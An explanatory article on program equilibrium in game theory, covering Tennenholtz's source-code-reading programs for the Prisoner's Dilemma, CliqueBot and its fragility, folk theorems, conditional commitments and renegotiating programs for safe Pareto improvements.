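# Program equilibrium: cooperation and folk theorems in games between programs that read each other's source code

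## Games in which the players submit programs

In game theory, program equilibrium applies to games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. The programs read one another's source code, and each then selects an action for its player. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* introduced the term in 2004. Its main example was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two self-interested players who meet once will both defect, although both would do better by cooperating. If the players submit programs, they can settle on a pair that cooperate, and neither player then gains by switching to another program. Later work, some of it called "open-source game theory", extends the result to almost any game and studies how to write programs that still cooperate when their code differs in trivial ways, such as by a stray space.

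Tennenholtz had fairly ordinary software in mind. In one of his examples, two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each does best if he keeps his own closed while the other's is open.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on the Prisoner's Dilemma at the Rand Corporation in 1950, usually get the credit for it. Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners in separate cells, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without first seeing the other's choice. Row's payoff comes first in the table.

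| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label these payoffs T for temptation (5), R for reward (3), P for punishment (1) and S for sucker (0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore gives Row a higher payoff whatever Column does, which means that it strictly dominates cooperation for Row, and the same holds for Column.

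A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only one in this game, because a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

Players can also randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. If Row and Column each toss a private fair coin to choose an action, the four cells of the table are equally likely and each player expects (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. A correlated strategy assigns probabilities to whole cells instead. Suppose both players watch the same fair coin, and only Row cooperates on heads and only Column on tails. Each then expects 2.5, and they never choose the same action, which they could not ensure if each tossed a private coin.

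A payoff pair is feasible if some strategy of this kind yields it on average. In some games it matters a good deal whether the players randomise independently or with a shared coin. In the running example it does not. Players who each cooperate independently with probability of about 0.634 also expect 2.5 apiece, and independent randomisation reaches every payoff pair in the quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5), because R is at least the average of T and S. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a game where the difference matters. Two players each choose to fight or relinquish. They get 2 each if both fight, 10 and 0 if only one fights, and nothing if both relinquish. With a shared coin that picks who relinquishes, each expects 5. With private coins, the most that both can expect is 3.125.

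Any agreement must give each player at least the payoff that player can be sure of without it. A player's minimax value is the lowest expected payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Column cooperates with probability q. Row's best reply is to defect, which yields 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Column minimizes this by setting q to zero, so Row's minimax value is 1, and by symmetry so is Column's.

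Payoffs are individually rational if every player gets at least their minimax value. The pair (5, 0) is feasible but not individually rational, since Column could secure 1 by defecting. The pair (4, 1.5) is both, and the players reach it if Column always cooperates and Row cooperates half the time. The pairs that are both feasible and individually rational form a smaller region with corners (1, 1), (4⅓, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4⅓). The only equilibrium payoff pair in ordinary one-shot play is the corner (1, 1).

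### Punishment in repeated play

The folk theorem for repeated games states that if a game goes on indefinitely and the players care enough about later rounds, then every feasible payoff combination that gives each player more than the minimax value is the average payoff of some Nash equilibrium. The players follow an agreed sequence of actions, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax value from then on. The players can easily correlate their actions by taking turns. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one defects in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, each averages 2.5. They can also sustain mutual cooperation. If another round follows with probability δ, permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ), while a player who defects now and faces defection ever after gets 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is one half or more.

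In a one-shot game δ is zero. There is no later round in which to punish a defection, so the threat that held the agreement together is gone. (A fixed and commonly known number of rounds does not help much either. Both players will defect in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the start.) Programs that read each other offer a substitute, because a program's code may reveal that it will defect, and the opponent's program can then respond before anyone has acted. Tennenholtz notes that programs make it possible to use the ideas behind the folk theorems in a one-shot game.

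### "I do what you do"

The natural wording for such a response, "I do what you do", does not work. If both players commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their commitments, and nothing determines which will happen. If one player commits to match and the other to do the opposite, no pair of actions is consistent with both commitments. Kalai and colleagues use this example and a commercial one, in which two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No two prices satisfy both advertisements, since each would have to be $50 below the other.

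Each commitment refers to the other player's final action, which in turn depends on the first player's action. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by having each commitment respond to the other player's commitment instead. For example, two shops can each post a price and advertise that they will undercut the other's posted price by $50. The posted prices are already in print, so if both shops post $500, both sell at $450.

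Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) kept conditions that refer to actions and looked for combinations of actions that satisfy all the conditions at once. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, object that many interesting cases have several such combinations or none, so the method is not an algorithm that a player could submit. Programs that take the opponent's text as input avoid this problem because the text is complete before any program runs.

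### The program game

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give a compact definition for two players. Start from a base game, the ordinary one-shot game, in which player i receives the payoff uᵢ(a₁, a₂) when the players take actions a₁ and a₂. Fix a set Σ of admissible programs. For any two programs π and π′ in Σ, write run(π ‖ π′) for the action that π outputs when its input is the text of π′. The players simultaneously submit programs π₁ and π₂, and the actions are

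a₁ = run(π₁ ‖ π₂) and a₂ = run(π₂ ‖ π₁).

Player i's payoff in the program game is Uᵢ(π₁, π₂) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂). This is an ordinary game whose actions are programs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair (π₁\*, π₂\*) such that U₁(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ U₁(π, π₂\*) for every π in Σ, and likewise for player 2. Tennenholtz's original version allows any number of players and lets a program output a mixed strategy, so a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma outputs probabilities of cooperating and defecting.

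A player who deviates in the base game changes only their own action. In the program game, deviating also changes the text that the opponent's program reads, which may change the opponent's action. All the new equilibria come from this effect on the opponent.

Any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which neither player randomises is still an equilibrium outcome when the players submit programs. Duclaux and colleagues assume that Σ contains every constant program, meaning a program that ignores its input and always outputs the same action. Let (a₁\*, a₂\*) be such an equilibrium, and suppose each player submits the constant program for their equilibrium action. If player 1 switches to a program that outputs some action a, player 2's program still outputs a₂\*. Player 1 then gets u₁(a, a₂\*), which is no more than u₁(a₁\*, a₂\*) because the original pair was an equilibrium. So in the Prisoner's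 Dilemma, two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, with payoffs (1, 1). If Σ also contains a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, two copies of it form another equilibrium, with payoffs (3, 3), so reading source code makes cooperation possible in equilibrium but does not guarantee it.

The restriction to players who do not randomise matters in this version of the game. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, the only equilibrium has both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. If a player tried to reproduce this by drawing at random between "always heads" and "always tails" and submitting the result, the opponent's program would read which of the two it faced and win every time. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this problem because their text contains only the probabilities, and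 the random draw happens after the programs have read each other.

### Programs that halt

The definition assumes that run(π ‖ π′) always exists, but this is false for programs in general. For example, a program may begin by executing its opponent's source code. If both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither ever outputs an action. The game then has no outcome and no payoffs.

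Tennenholtz deals with the difficulty by keeping the language small. His programs can assign values to variables, compare files, branch with IF, THEN and ELSE, and name an action. They contain no loops, so they always stop. For richer languages, he would require every program to reach an action whatever the other programs contain. A player who submits a program that breaks the rules of the language gets a payoff worse than any in the base game, and the other players get one better than any in it, so nobody has a reason to submit a faulty program.

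Duclaux and colleagues place the condition on the whole set Σ, which they call mutually halting if every program in it halts and outputs an action when given any program in the set as input. J. V. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed limiting computing time or the number of steps. He also considered a weaker rule, under which a program need only stop eventually. A program could then simulate its opponent for N steps and defect if no answer had appeared. Programs with larger N could predict the moves of programs with smaller N. For any program there would be another that could predict it, but no program could predict all the others.

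Whether two programs are in equilibrium depends on which programs these rules admit, because neither player may be able to gain by switching to another program in Σ. A wider language leaves more deviations to check.

### Programs that refer to their own text

Many useful programs also need access to their own source code, either to compare the opponent's program with it or to determine how the opponent would respond to them in particular. The simplest arrangement is for the computer to supply the text. In Tennenholtz's two-player example, the submitted files are named P1 and P2, and the program tests whether P1 = P2. His language for larger games has a keyword, MYPROGRAM, that stands for the text of the program in which it occurs.

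Without such a keyword, a program can still compare the opponent's text with its own if it is a quine, a program that reconstructs its full text from a shorter part. It cannot simply contain a complete copy of itself, because it would then have to be longer than itself. J. V. Howard wrote out a quine of this kind in plain English. Let s be a passage of instructions, and let the whole program consist of s followed by s again in quotation marks. Following s, the program takes the quoted passage and checks that the opponent's text consists of that passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. Only the program's own text, s"s", passes. Howard's BASIC version has 37 lines: eighteen of instructions, eighteen of data that repeat them, and an END.

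Mathematical logic also provides general methods for constructing self-reference. LaVictoire and colleagues point to the diagonal lemma, which yields formulas of arithmetic that refer to themselves, and to Kleene's recursion theorem, which does the same for computable functions. Self-reference is therefore easy to achieve, and what programs can do depends mainly on the requirement that they halt.

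### Early history

Work on such conditional strategies began before anyone treated them as programs. In his 1971 book *Paradoxes of Rationality*, Nigel Howard avoided the circle of mutual imitation by arranging strategies in levels, which he called metagames. The lowest level is the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. One level up, Column may choose a rule that responds to Row's action. There are four such rules: always cooperate, always defect, imitate, and do the opposite. At the next level, Row may choose a rule that responds to Column's *rule*, and cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Column imitates, and Row cooperates if Column's rule is to imitate and defects against the other three. Both get 3. If Column switches to constant defection, Row defects and Column gets 1. If Column switches to either other rule, Row defects while Column cooperates, and Column gets 0. If Row switches to defecting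 against the imitator, Column defects too and Row gets only 1.

The hierarchy guarantees an outcome, but it gives the players different roles, and they have no way to settle who takes which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of how they would decide which level to play on, and which of them is to imitate while the other responds to imitation. In *Prisoner's dilemma*, Nigel Howard (1976) himself called his solution descriptive and not normative. Kalai and colleagues observe that the model found few applications, perhaps because of its complexity.

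J. V. Howard, of the London School of Economics, started from Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum, so each should cooperate, knowing that the other will too. To examine this argument without disputes about free will and backward causation, Howard followed an idea of Ken Binmore's and assumed that the players know each other's programs, rather than that they know each other to be rational. In a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a program that recognises its own text can then cooperate with its twin at no risk. Binmore had written of players who exchange their code numbers before the game, but as LaVictoire and colleagues note, he rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

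Shortly before his paper went to print, J. V. Howard learned that R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had reached the same result independently. McAfee's 1984 article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions", which was still unpublished, expressed the self-recognising program as a formula of recursion theory, whereas Howard had written working code. In 1998 Ariel Rubinstein discussed games between Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, in a textbook on bounded rationality.

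The self-recognising program was about twenty years old when Tennenholtz rediscovered it. His contribution was to treat the choice of a program as a move in a game, define equilibrium for that choice, and ask which payoffs such equilibria can reach in an arbitrary game with any number of players.

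## The program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself

The program that Tennenholtz gives for the Prisoner's Dilemma contains a single test:

    IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0);
    ELSE DO(0, 1);
    STOP;

P1 and P2 are the submitted texts, and the instruction DO(x, y) makes the player cooperate with probability x and defect with probability y. The program therefore cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects if they differ in any way. Tennenholtz took the idea from John von Neumann's 1945 draft report on the EDVAC, an early computer. Von Neumann explained that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that it or another program can read and compare with other files.

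In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the "clique" of programs identical to itself. They also use the name for J. V. Howard's and McAfee's earlier programs.

### The equilibrium

Tennenholtz's Theorem 1 states that the Prisoner's Dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. To prove it, suppose that both submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. Now let Column submit any other text. The test P1 = P2 fails, so Row's program defects. If Column's new program cooperates with probability p, Column gets 1 − p, which is at least 2 less than before. The same argument applies to Row. The proof works for any payoffs with T > R > P > S, since a player who switches gets at most P, which is less than R.

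The construction also works in any language that can express CliqueBot, as long as all admissible programs halt. CliqueBot responds the same way to every text except its own, so it makes no difference how sophisticated the deviating program is.

Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, but either player can switch to CliqueBot and still get 1. CliqueBot defects against every program except a copy of itself, so it gets 5 against a program that always cooperates. A player would do worse with CliqueBot than with constant defection only if the opponent's program cooperated with constant defectors but not with CliqueBot, and it would be odd to submit such a program.

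J. V. Howard anticipated the objection that two players with the same program are effectively one individual, so they are not really playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge accept the objection, and partly for that reason they want a looser test than identity. The objection is stronger in Howard's setting, where the programs are the players. In Tennenholtz's, the players are the people who submit the programs. They have separate payoffs and each could have submitted a different program, so they are playing a real game even if they submit the same text.

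### Copies that differ slightly

The equilibrium requires the two players to submit identical text. Howard noted that a few added spaces would turn a program into a different type of player. An extra comment or a different variable name has the same effect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine someone from a different community writing a slightly different CliqueBot, so that the two versions defect on each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one program written in C++ and another in Python.

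The order of the branches also matters. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave this example in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026). One player writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The players have the same intention, but their programs differ, so both defect and each player gets 1.

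The loss is easy to calculate. Let m be the probability that the two texts match. Each player gets 3 if they match and 1 if they do not, so each expects

3m + 1(1 − m) = 1 + 2m.

If ten versions of CliqueBot are in circulation and each player picks one at random, m is one tenth and each player expects a payoff of 1.2, so nine tenths of the gain from cooperation is lost. Each small detail that the players settle by separate coin tosses, such as tabs or spaces, or upper or lower case, halves m. With four such details, the texts match one time in sixteen and each player expects 1.125.

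Neither player can fix this alone. If the opponent picks at random among ten versions, submitting any of the ten gives a player 1.2 on average and any other program gives at most 1, so it is an equilibrium for both players to pick at random. If a player instead knows that half of all opponents use a certain version, submitting that version gives 2 on average. Everyone then has a reason to switch to the most common version, if they can tell which one it is.

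In all these cases, CliqueBot fails to recognize a willing partner, but it is still protected against defectors. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with an opponent whose text is identical to its own, and that opponent runs the same test on the same two texts and so cooperates too. A stray space can reduce a player's payoff from 3 to 1, but never to 0. The player therefore always gets at least the minimax value of 1, which constant defection would also guarantee.

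In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) calls the exact-copy equilibrium fragile and unlikely to come about in practice. How unlikely depends on where the programs come from. He told AXRP that copies of the same software are common, so two copies of one language model might well face each other in a game. In that case, m would be close to 1. If two teams wrote their programs independently, at different times and for more complicated tasks, m would be close to 0.

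Two identical CliqueBots meet the definition of program equilibrium whether or not players would ever arrive at the same text. Researchers who look for robust programs, which still cooperate despite differences in wording, usually appeal to intuition and concrete examples. Oesterheld recalled a game theorist at a conference who found it strange that nobody had turned robustness into a formal solution concept.

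### Agreeing on a text

The players can avoid this problem by agreeing beforehand on a program text to submit. The agreement does not have to be binding, because once Row expects Column to submit the agreed text, Row's best reply is to submit it too. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement like this achieves nothing, because both players will defect whatever they have promised. A third party could also publish a standard text, but if there were two rival standards, the players might again submit different texts. Neither approach helps players who cannot communicate and have no common standard.

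A player who expects several versions could instead give the program a list of acceptable texts. Barasz and colleagues warn that the player must list only programs that will cooperate in return. If Row's program lists Column's text but Column's program accepts only its own, Row cooperates, Column defects, and Row gets 0. Two programs also cannot each contain the other's full text, since each would have to be longer than the other, so the list has to describe some of its members by a pattern. Barasz and colleagues' main objection is that the player does all the reasoning about whom to trust in advance, and the program cannot apply that reasoning to an opponent that isn't on the list.

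Looser tests of the opponent's source code are easier to pass but also to exploit. In an early tournament of programs that read each other's code, some entrants checked only whether the opponent's code contained a certain word. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained the words these entrants looked for and defected anyway.

A safer way to loosen the test is to normalise both texts before comparing them. The program removes comments and extra spaces, renames variables in order of appearance, perhaps puts the branches in a fixed order, and then checks whether the results match. CliqueBot remains unexploitable as long as each step leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, because two programs with the same normalised text then act alike, and if one cooperates, the other does too.

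Normalisation removes only the differences that its author thought of. It will not match two programs that reach the same decisions by different methods. The normalising routine is also part of the program, so if Row's routine renames variables and Column's only strips comments, the two programs still differ after normalisation and defect on each other. The players must therefore agree on a normaliser, though no longer on every space.

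Nakayama generalised this repair in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (2000). He replaced identity with "kinship", a relation that sorts programs into classes and that a computer can always check. Using a version of Kleene's recursion theorem, he proved that there are programs that recognise their own kin, so mutual cooperation extends beyond exact copies. However, he proved that under a given kinship relation, no such program can recognise the members of another class of kin-recognising programs, so it still defects against them. He also showed that every kin-recognising program has a counterpart that sacrifices itself to the first program's kin, cooperating with them while they defect.

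### Comparing what the programs do

To avoid depending on wording, a program could check whether its opponent behaves as it does. Van der Hoek and colleagues describe such a program, which cooperates if the two texts have the same *meaning*, but dismiss it as unrealistic. The obstacle is Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every program text, whether the function that the text computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do.

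The obstacle remains even if every player's program must halt. For any program M, we can write a player that first runs M for as many steps as the opponent's text has characters. If M has stopped by then, the player cooperates. Otherwise it does whatever CliqueBot would do. This player always halts, and it behaves like CliqueBot against every opponent exactly when M never stops. A program that could always tell whether a player behaves like CliqueBot could therefore be used to decide whether any given program ever stops, which is the halting problem and cannot be solved in general by any program.

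The theorem rules out only a test that is right about every program. A test that sometimes gives no answer can still be useful, provided the player defects when that happens. For example, FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it, and ε-grounded FairBot usually runs the opponent's program to see what it does. Other programs use a measure of how similar the opponent is to them. A designer can also replace a property that is hard to check with an easier one. Whether a program's action depends on its private random numbers is undecidable, so Cooper and colleagues have their programs check whether the program reads those numbers at all.

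Even a perfect test of behaviour would not classify the two programs in Oesterheld's example as the same, because, as AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out, they behave differently. Each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. If a program's behaviour is the list of its responses to all possible opponents, then any two CliqueBots with different texts behave differently.

Comparing the programs' behaviour instead of their text does not solve the problem either. Suppose Row and Column submit differently worded programs, each of which cooperates with any program that behaves as it does and defects against the rest. If the two behave alike, each cooperates with the other, which is consistent with their behaving alike. If they behave differently, each cooperates with itself and defects against the other, so they do treat the same opponent differently. Both cases are consistent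 with the rule, so it does not determine what the programs will do.

### Conditions on the other player's action

Van der Hoek and colleagues' own proposal replaces the comparison of programs with a method borrowed from model checking, a technique for verifying that a finite-state system satisfies a logical formula. Each player submits a small decision tree with a condition on every branch. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the tree has two branches: cooperate if the condition holds, and otherwise defect. The condition is a formula about the players' actions, such as "Column cooperates". One then checks each possible combination of actions, without running the trees as programs, and keeps those that are coherent, meaning that the condition is true for every player who cooperates and false for every player who defects.

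In their version of Tennenholtz's program, each player cooperates if and only if the other does. In another of their examples, Row cooperates if and only if both players cooperate, while Column defects if and only if both defect. The table shows which combinations are coherent in each case.

| Row, Column | Payoffs | Each cooperates if and only if the other does | Row cooperates only if both do; Column defects only if both do |
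|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | coherent | coherent |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | not coherent | not coherent |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | not coherent | coherent |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | coherent | coherent |

The first pair of conditions fixes the fault in CliqueBot because the method evaluates whether a condition is true, regardless of its wording. Column could write "it is not the case that Row does not cooperate", and the coherent outcomes would stay the same. The conditions also protect the players as CliqueBot does, since a player with such a condition never cooperates in a coherent outcome where the other defects.

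However, two identical CliqueBots always cooperate, whereas the corresponding pair of conditions also allows mutual defection. The second pair allows three outcomes, in which Column's payoff is 3, 0 or 1. A player whose condition is "cooperate if and only if I defect" leaves no coherent outcome, whatever the other player submits. Larger groups can also have more than one coherent outcome. If each member of a committee votes yes if and only if all the others do, unanimous approval and unanimous rejection are both coherent.

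Van der Hoek and colleagues show that exactly one outcome is coherent if no player's decision depends on itself, either directly or through other players' decisions. This condition holds for unconditional actions and, in repeated games, for responses to earlier rounds. It fails when two players each make their cooperation depend on the other's in the same round, which is the case that matters in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They also prove that deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete. A proposed outcome can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

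They do not regard multiple outcomes as a defect, since a game can also have several Nash equilibria, or none if players cannot randomise. But in a game with several Nash equilibria each player still chooses an action, while players who have submitted conditions need a further rule to choose their actions for them.

That rule also determines whether the conditions are in equilibrium, because coherence does not depend on payoffs. Suppose Row and Column each cooperate if and only if the other does. If the rule selects mutual cooperation from the two coherent outcomes, neither player can gain by changing conditions, provided that a deviator cannot gain by making every outcome incoherent. A deviator can never get 5, because the other player cooperates only if the deviator does. If the rule selects mutual defection instead, the conditions are not in equilibrium, because Column can gain by switching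 to unconditional cooperation. Row's condition is then met, both cooperate, and Column's payoff rises from 1 to 3.

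## Tennenholtz's folk theorem: one punishment program for any game

CliqueBot relies on the fact that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players keep the agreement by cooperating and either can be punished by defection. In other games, the players may have to take different actions, and the right punishment may depend on who deviated. Tennenholtz's second theorem extends the equilibrium to every finite game, with any number of players, using one program that specifies each player's agreed action and the punishment for each possible deviator.

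### How the program works

The players start with a target, which is one strategy for each of them, possibly mixed. They also need a punishment for each player i, meaning independent mixed strategies for everyone else that hold i to the minimax value vᵢ. In outline, the program for n players is:

    X(i, j) := player j's part in punishing player i    [a line for each i ≠ j]
    X(i, i) := player i's part in the target            [a line for each i]
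    IF MYINDEX ≠ i THEN                                 [a test for each i]
        IF Pi ≠ MYPROGRAM THEN { DO(X(i, MYINDEX)); STOP; }
    DO(X(MYINDEX, MYINDEX));
    STOP;

The first two kinds of line store strategies. With three players, there are six punishment strategies and three target strategies. Every player's program contains all nine, including those that only the other players would use, because all the players must submit the same text. The keyword MYINDEX stands for the number of the player who submitted the program, so identical texts can still produce different actions.

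The program then goes through the players in order and compares each text with its own. (The condition MYINDEX ≠ i skips the player's own text, which would match anyway.) If player 2's text is the first that differs, player 3's program looks up X(2, 3), carries out player 3's part in punishing player 2, and stops. If all the texts match, the program reaches its last instruction and plays its part in the target. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with mutual cooperation as the target, it behaves just like CliqueBot.

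To prove that this is an equilibrium, suppose the target gives every player i at least vᵢ. If everyone submits the program, all the texts match and the players carry out the target. If player i alone submits a different text, the other players' programs detect the mismatch and together carry out the punishment of i. Player i's new program may read that punishment in the others' text and choose its best reply, but vᵢ is by definition the most that player i can expect against it. Player i was already getting at least vᵢ, so switching does not increase its expected payoff.

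Some punishments have to be random. In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a punisher can hold the opponent to an expected payoff of one half only by playing heads and tails with equal probability. The program's text specifies only those probabilities, so a deviator who reads it can't predict which side the punisher will play.

The theorem covers deviations by one player at a time. If players 1 and 2 both switch programs, player 3's program stops at the first mismatch and punishes only player 1, so the pair may gain at player 3's expense. LaVictoire and colleagues mention later work by Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz on equilibria that withstand coalitions. The theorem also leaves out payoffs that require a shared coin flip, because the players randomise independently.

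### Can a program equilibrium give a player less than the minimax value?

Tennenholtz states the result as an equality: the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. His proof shows only that all such payoffs are equilibrium payoffs. The converse requires that no program equilibrium leaves a player with less than the minimax value. (Feasibility is immediate, since the programs output independent mixed strategies.)

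In the base game, a player who gets less than the minimax value can switch to a best reply. In the program game, the opponents' programs may respond to the player's new program text with actions that leave the player worse off, so the player needs a program that does well against every possible response.

With two players, such a program exists. John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in a finite two-player game

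max over s₁ of min over s₂ of u₁(s₁, s₂) = min over s₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are mixed strategies. The right-hand side is v₁. The strategy s₁ that attains the maximum on the left is player 1's maximin strategy, and it yields at least v₁ whatever player 2 does. Player 1 can submit a constant program that outputs it. Player 2's program can read the probabilities and respond as harshly as possible, and player 1 still gets v₁. No program equilibrium can give player 1 less, since player 1 would switch to the constant program.

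This argument can fail with three players. Suppose player 1 hides a coin in the left or right box, and players 2 and 3 each choose a box. They find the coin only if both choose the box that contains it. Player 1 gets 1 if the coin stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and players 2 and 3 always get 0.

If players 2 and 3 choose independently, their best strategy is for each to pick a box at random with equal probability. They then find player 1's coin one time in four, wherever it is, so v₁ is ¾. But a constant program can guarantee player 1 at most ½. If it hides the coin on the left with probability x, the other two programs can read x in its source code and both go to the likelier box, so they can coordinate without shared randomness.

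An equilibrium can then give player 1 less than the minimax value of ¾. Suppose player 1's program hides the coin on the left with probability 0.4. The other two programs both open the left box if player 1's program has exactly that text, and otherwise both open whichever box is more likely to hold the coin. Player 1 gets 0.6. If player 1 may submit only constant programs, every alternative yields at most 0.5. Players 2 and 3 have nothing to gain or lose, so this is an equilibrium.

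This case cannot arise in Tennenholtz's language, because its conditions can test whether two texts are equal but cannot extract a probability from a text. Suppose player 1 submits a text that differs from all the others, which is always possible by adding a redundant instruction. The other programs then output the same independent mixed strategies whatever else that text contains. Player 1 can work out these strategies and submit a constant program that plays a best reply to them, which yields at least v₁. The converse therefore holds in his language for any number of players.

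The result thus depends on what programs may do with one another's text. Cooper and colleagues restate the theorem as an "if and only if" that holds when the programs are suitably restricted. Kalai and colleagues impose a different restriction in their two-player model, where a player may always act without a commitment and the opponent's device may not distinguish between uncommitted actions. The same rule would protect player 1 in the coin game, as long as each player submits a single program.

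### An equilibrium in which one player gains nothing

Individual rationality is a weak requirement, as a lopsided agreement in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. Let the target be that player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects with probability ⅔. The expected payoffs are

player 1: ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 3 = 13/3, and player 2: ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 3 = 1.

The program stores (⅓, ⅔) as player 1's part in the target, (1, 0) as player 2's part, and (0, 1), certain defection, as the punishment for either player. If player 2 submits anything else, player 1's program defects and player 2 gets at most 1. If player 1 submits anything else, player 2's program defects and player 1's payoff falls from 13/3 to at most 1. So this is a program equilibrium, although player 2's expected payoff is only the punishment payoff of 1, and player 2 gets the sucker's payoff of 0 in two plays out of three.

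Player 2 gains nothing by taking part, because a program that always defects would also yield 1, and player 1 would then get 1 as well. Since player 2's two payoffs are equal, rounding can destroy the equilibrium. Tennenholtz points out that real computers store probabilities to a limited precision. With eight binary digits, the nearest values to ⅔ are 170/256 and 171/256. If player 1 defects with probability 170/256, player 2 expects about 1.008 and the equilibrium survives. If the probability is 171/256, player 2 expects about 0.996 and would do better to defect.

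The mirror image, with payoffs (1, 13/3), is also an equilibrium, and so are (3, 3), (1, 1) and every other pair in the region between them. The theorem identifies the agreements the players could sustain, but it gives no reason to expect the equal division rather than the lopsided one, or even an outcome better than mutual defection. Player 1 would prefer a program that targets (13/3, 1) and player 2 would prefer one that targets (1, 13/3). If each submits their favourite, the program texts do not match.

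Both programs then punish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1. In any two-player game, each player gets at most their minimax value, since the other program plays a strategy that holds them to it. Reading source code makes many more outcomes sustainable and leaves the players to bargain over which one to play.

### Renegotiation between programs

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, look for ways to limit the damage when this bargaining fails. In their model, each player has beliefs about the program the other will submit, and submits a program that is best given those beliefs. The beliefs may be wrong, so the players need not be in a Nash equilibrium.

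In their main example, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. There are three slots, and they meet only if both assistants name the same one. Slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, slot 2 is worth 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, both players get 0. If both assistants run Tennenholtz's program but with different target slots, they punish each other, and each player's expected payoff is only 3/7.

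Failure can also come from overconfidence. Suppose player 1 thinks there is more than a one-third chance that player 2's program will name slot 2 but give way to the program "always slot 1", and otherwise expects it to name slot 2 regardless. Then "always slot 1" is the better choice for player 1, because it yields 3 whenever player 2 gives way, while accepting slot 2 yields a certain 1. If player 2 reasons in the same way, the programs name slots 1 and 2, and both players get 0.

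A safe Pareto improvement changes the players' programs so that, whatever the original programs were, no player is ever worse off than under them and someone is sometimes better off. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed the idea in 2022. For example, two parties who would fight over a territory could instruct their delegates to hold a lottery instead, giving each side a chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war.

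DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from programs that renegotiate. Each program contains an ordinary program as its default and a rule that maps every outcome to one that is at least as good for both players. It runs as follows:

1. It checks whether the opponent's program also has this form. If not, it plays its default against that program.
2. It works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
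3. It applies both players' rules to that outcome. If they give the same result, it plays its part in it.
4. If the results differ, it plays what its default would have played against the other default.

If both rules turn every clash into slot 3, the two stubborn assistants get 1 each instead of 0. A player may worry that being willing to renegotiate weakens their bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that this willingness does no harm if the player is certain that nobody will punish it. No punishment here means that a program that doesn't renegotiate with the player's program treats that program exactly as it would treat the default. The player then gets the default result when renegotiation fails, and at least as much when it succeeds.

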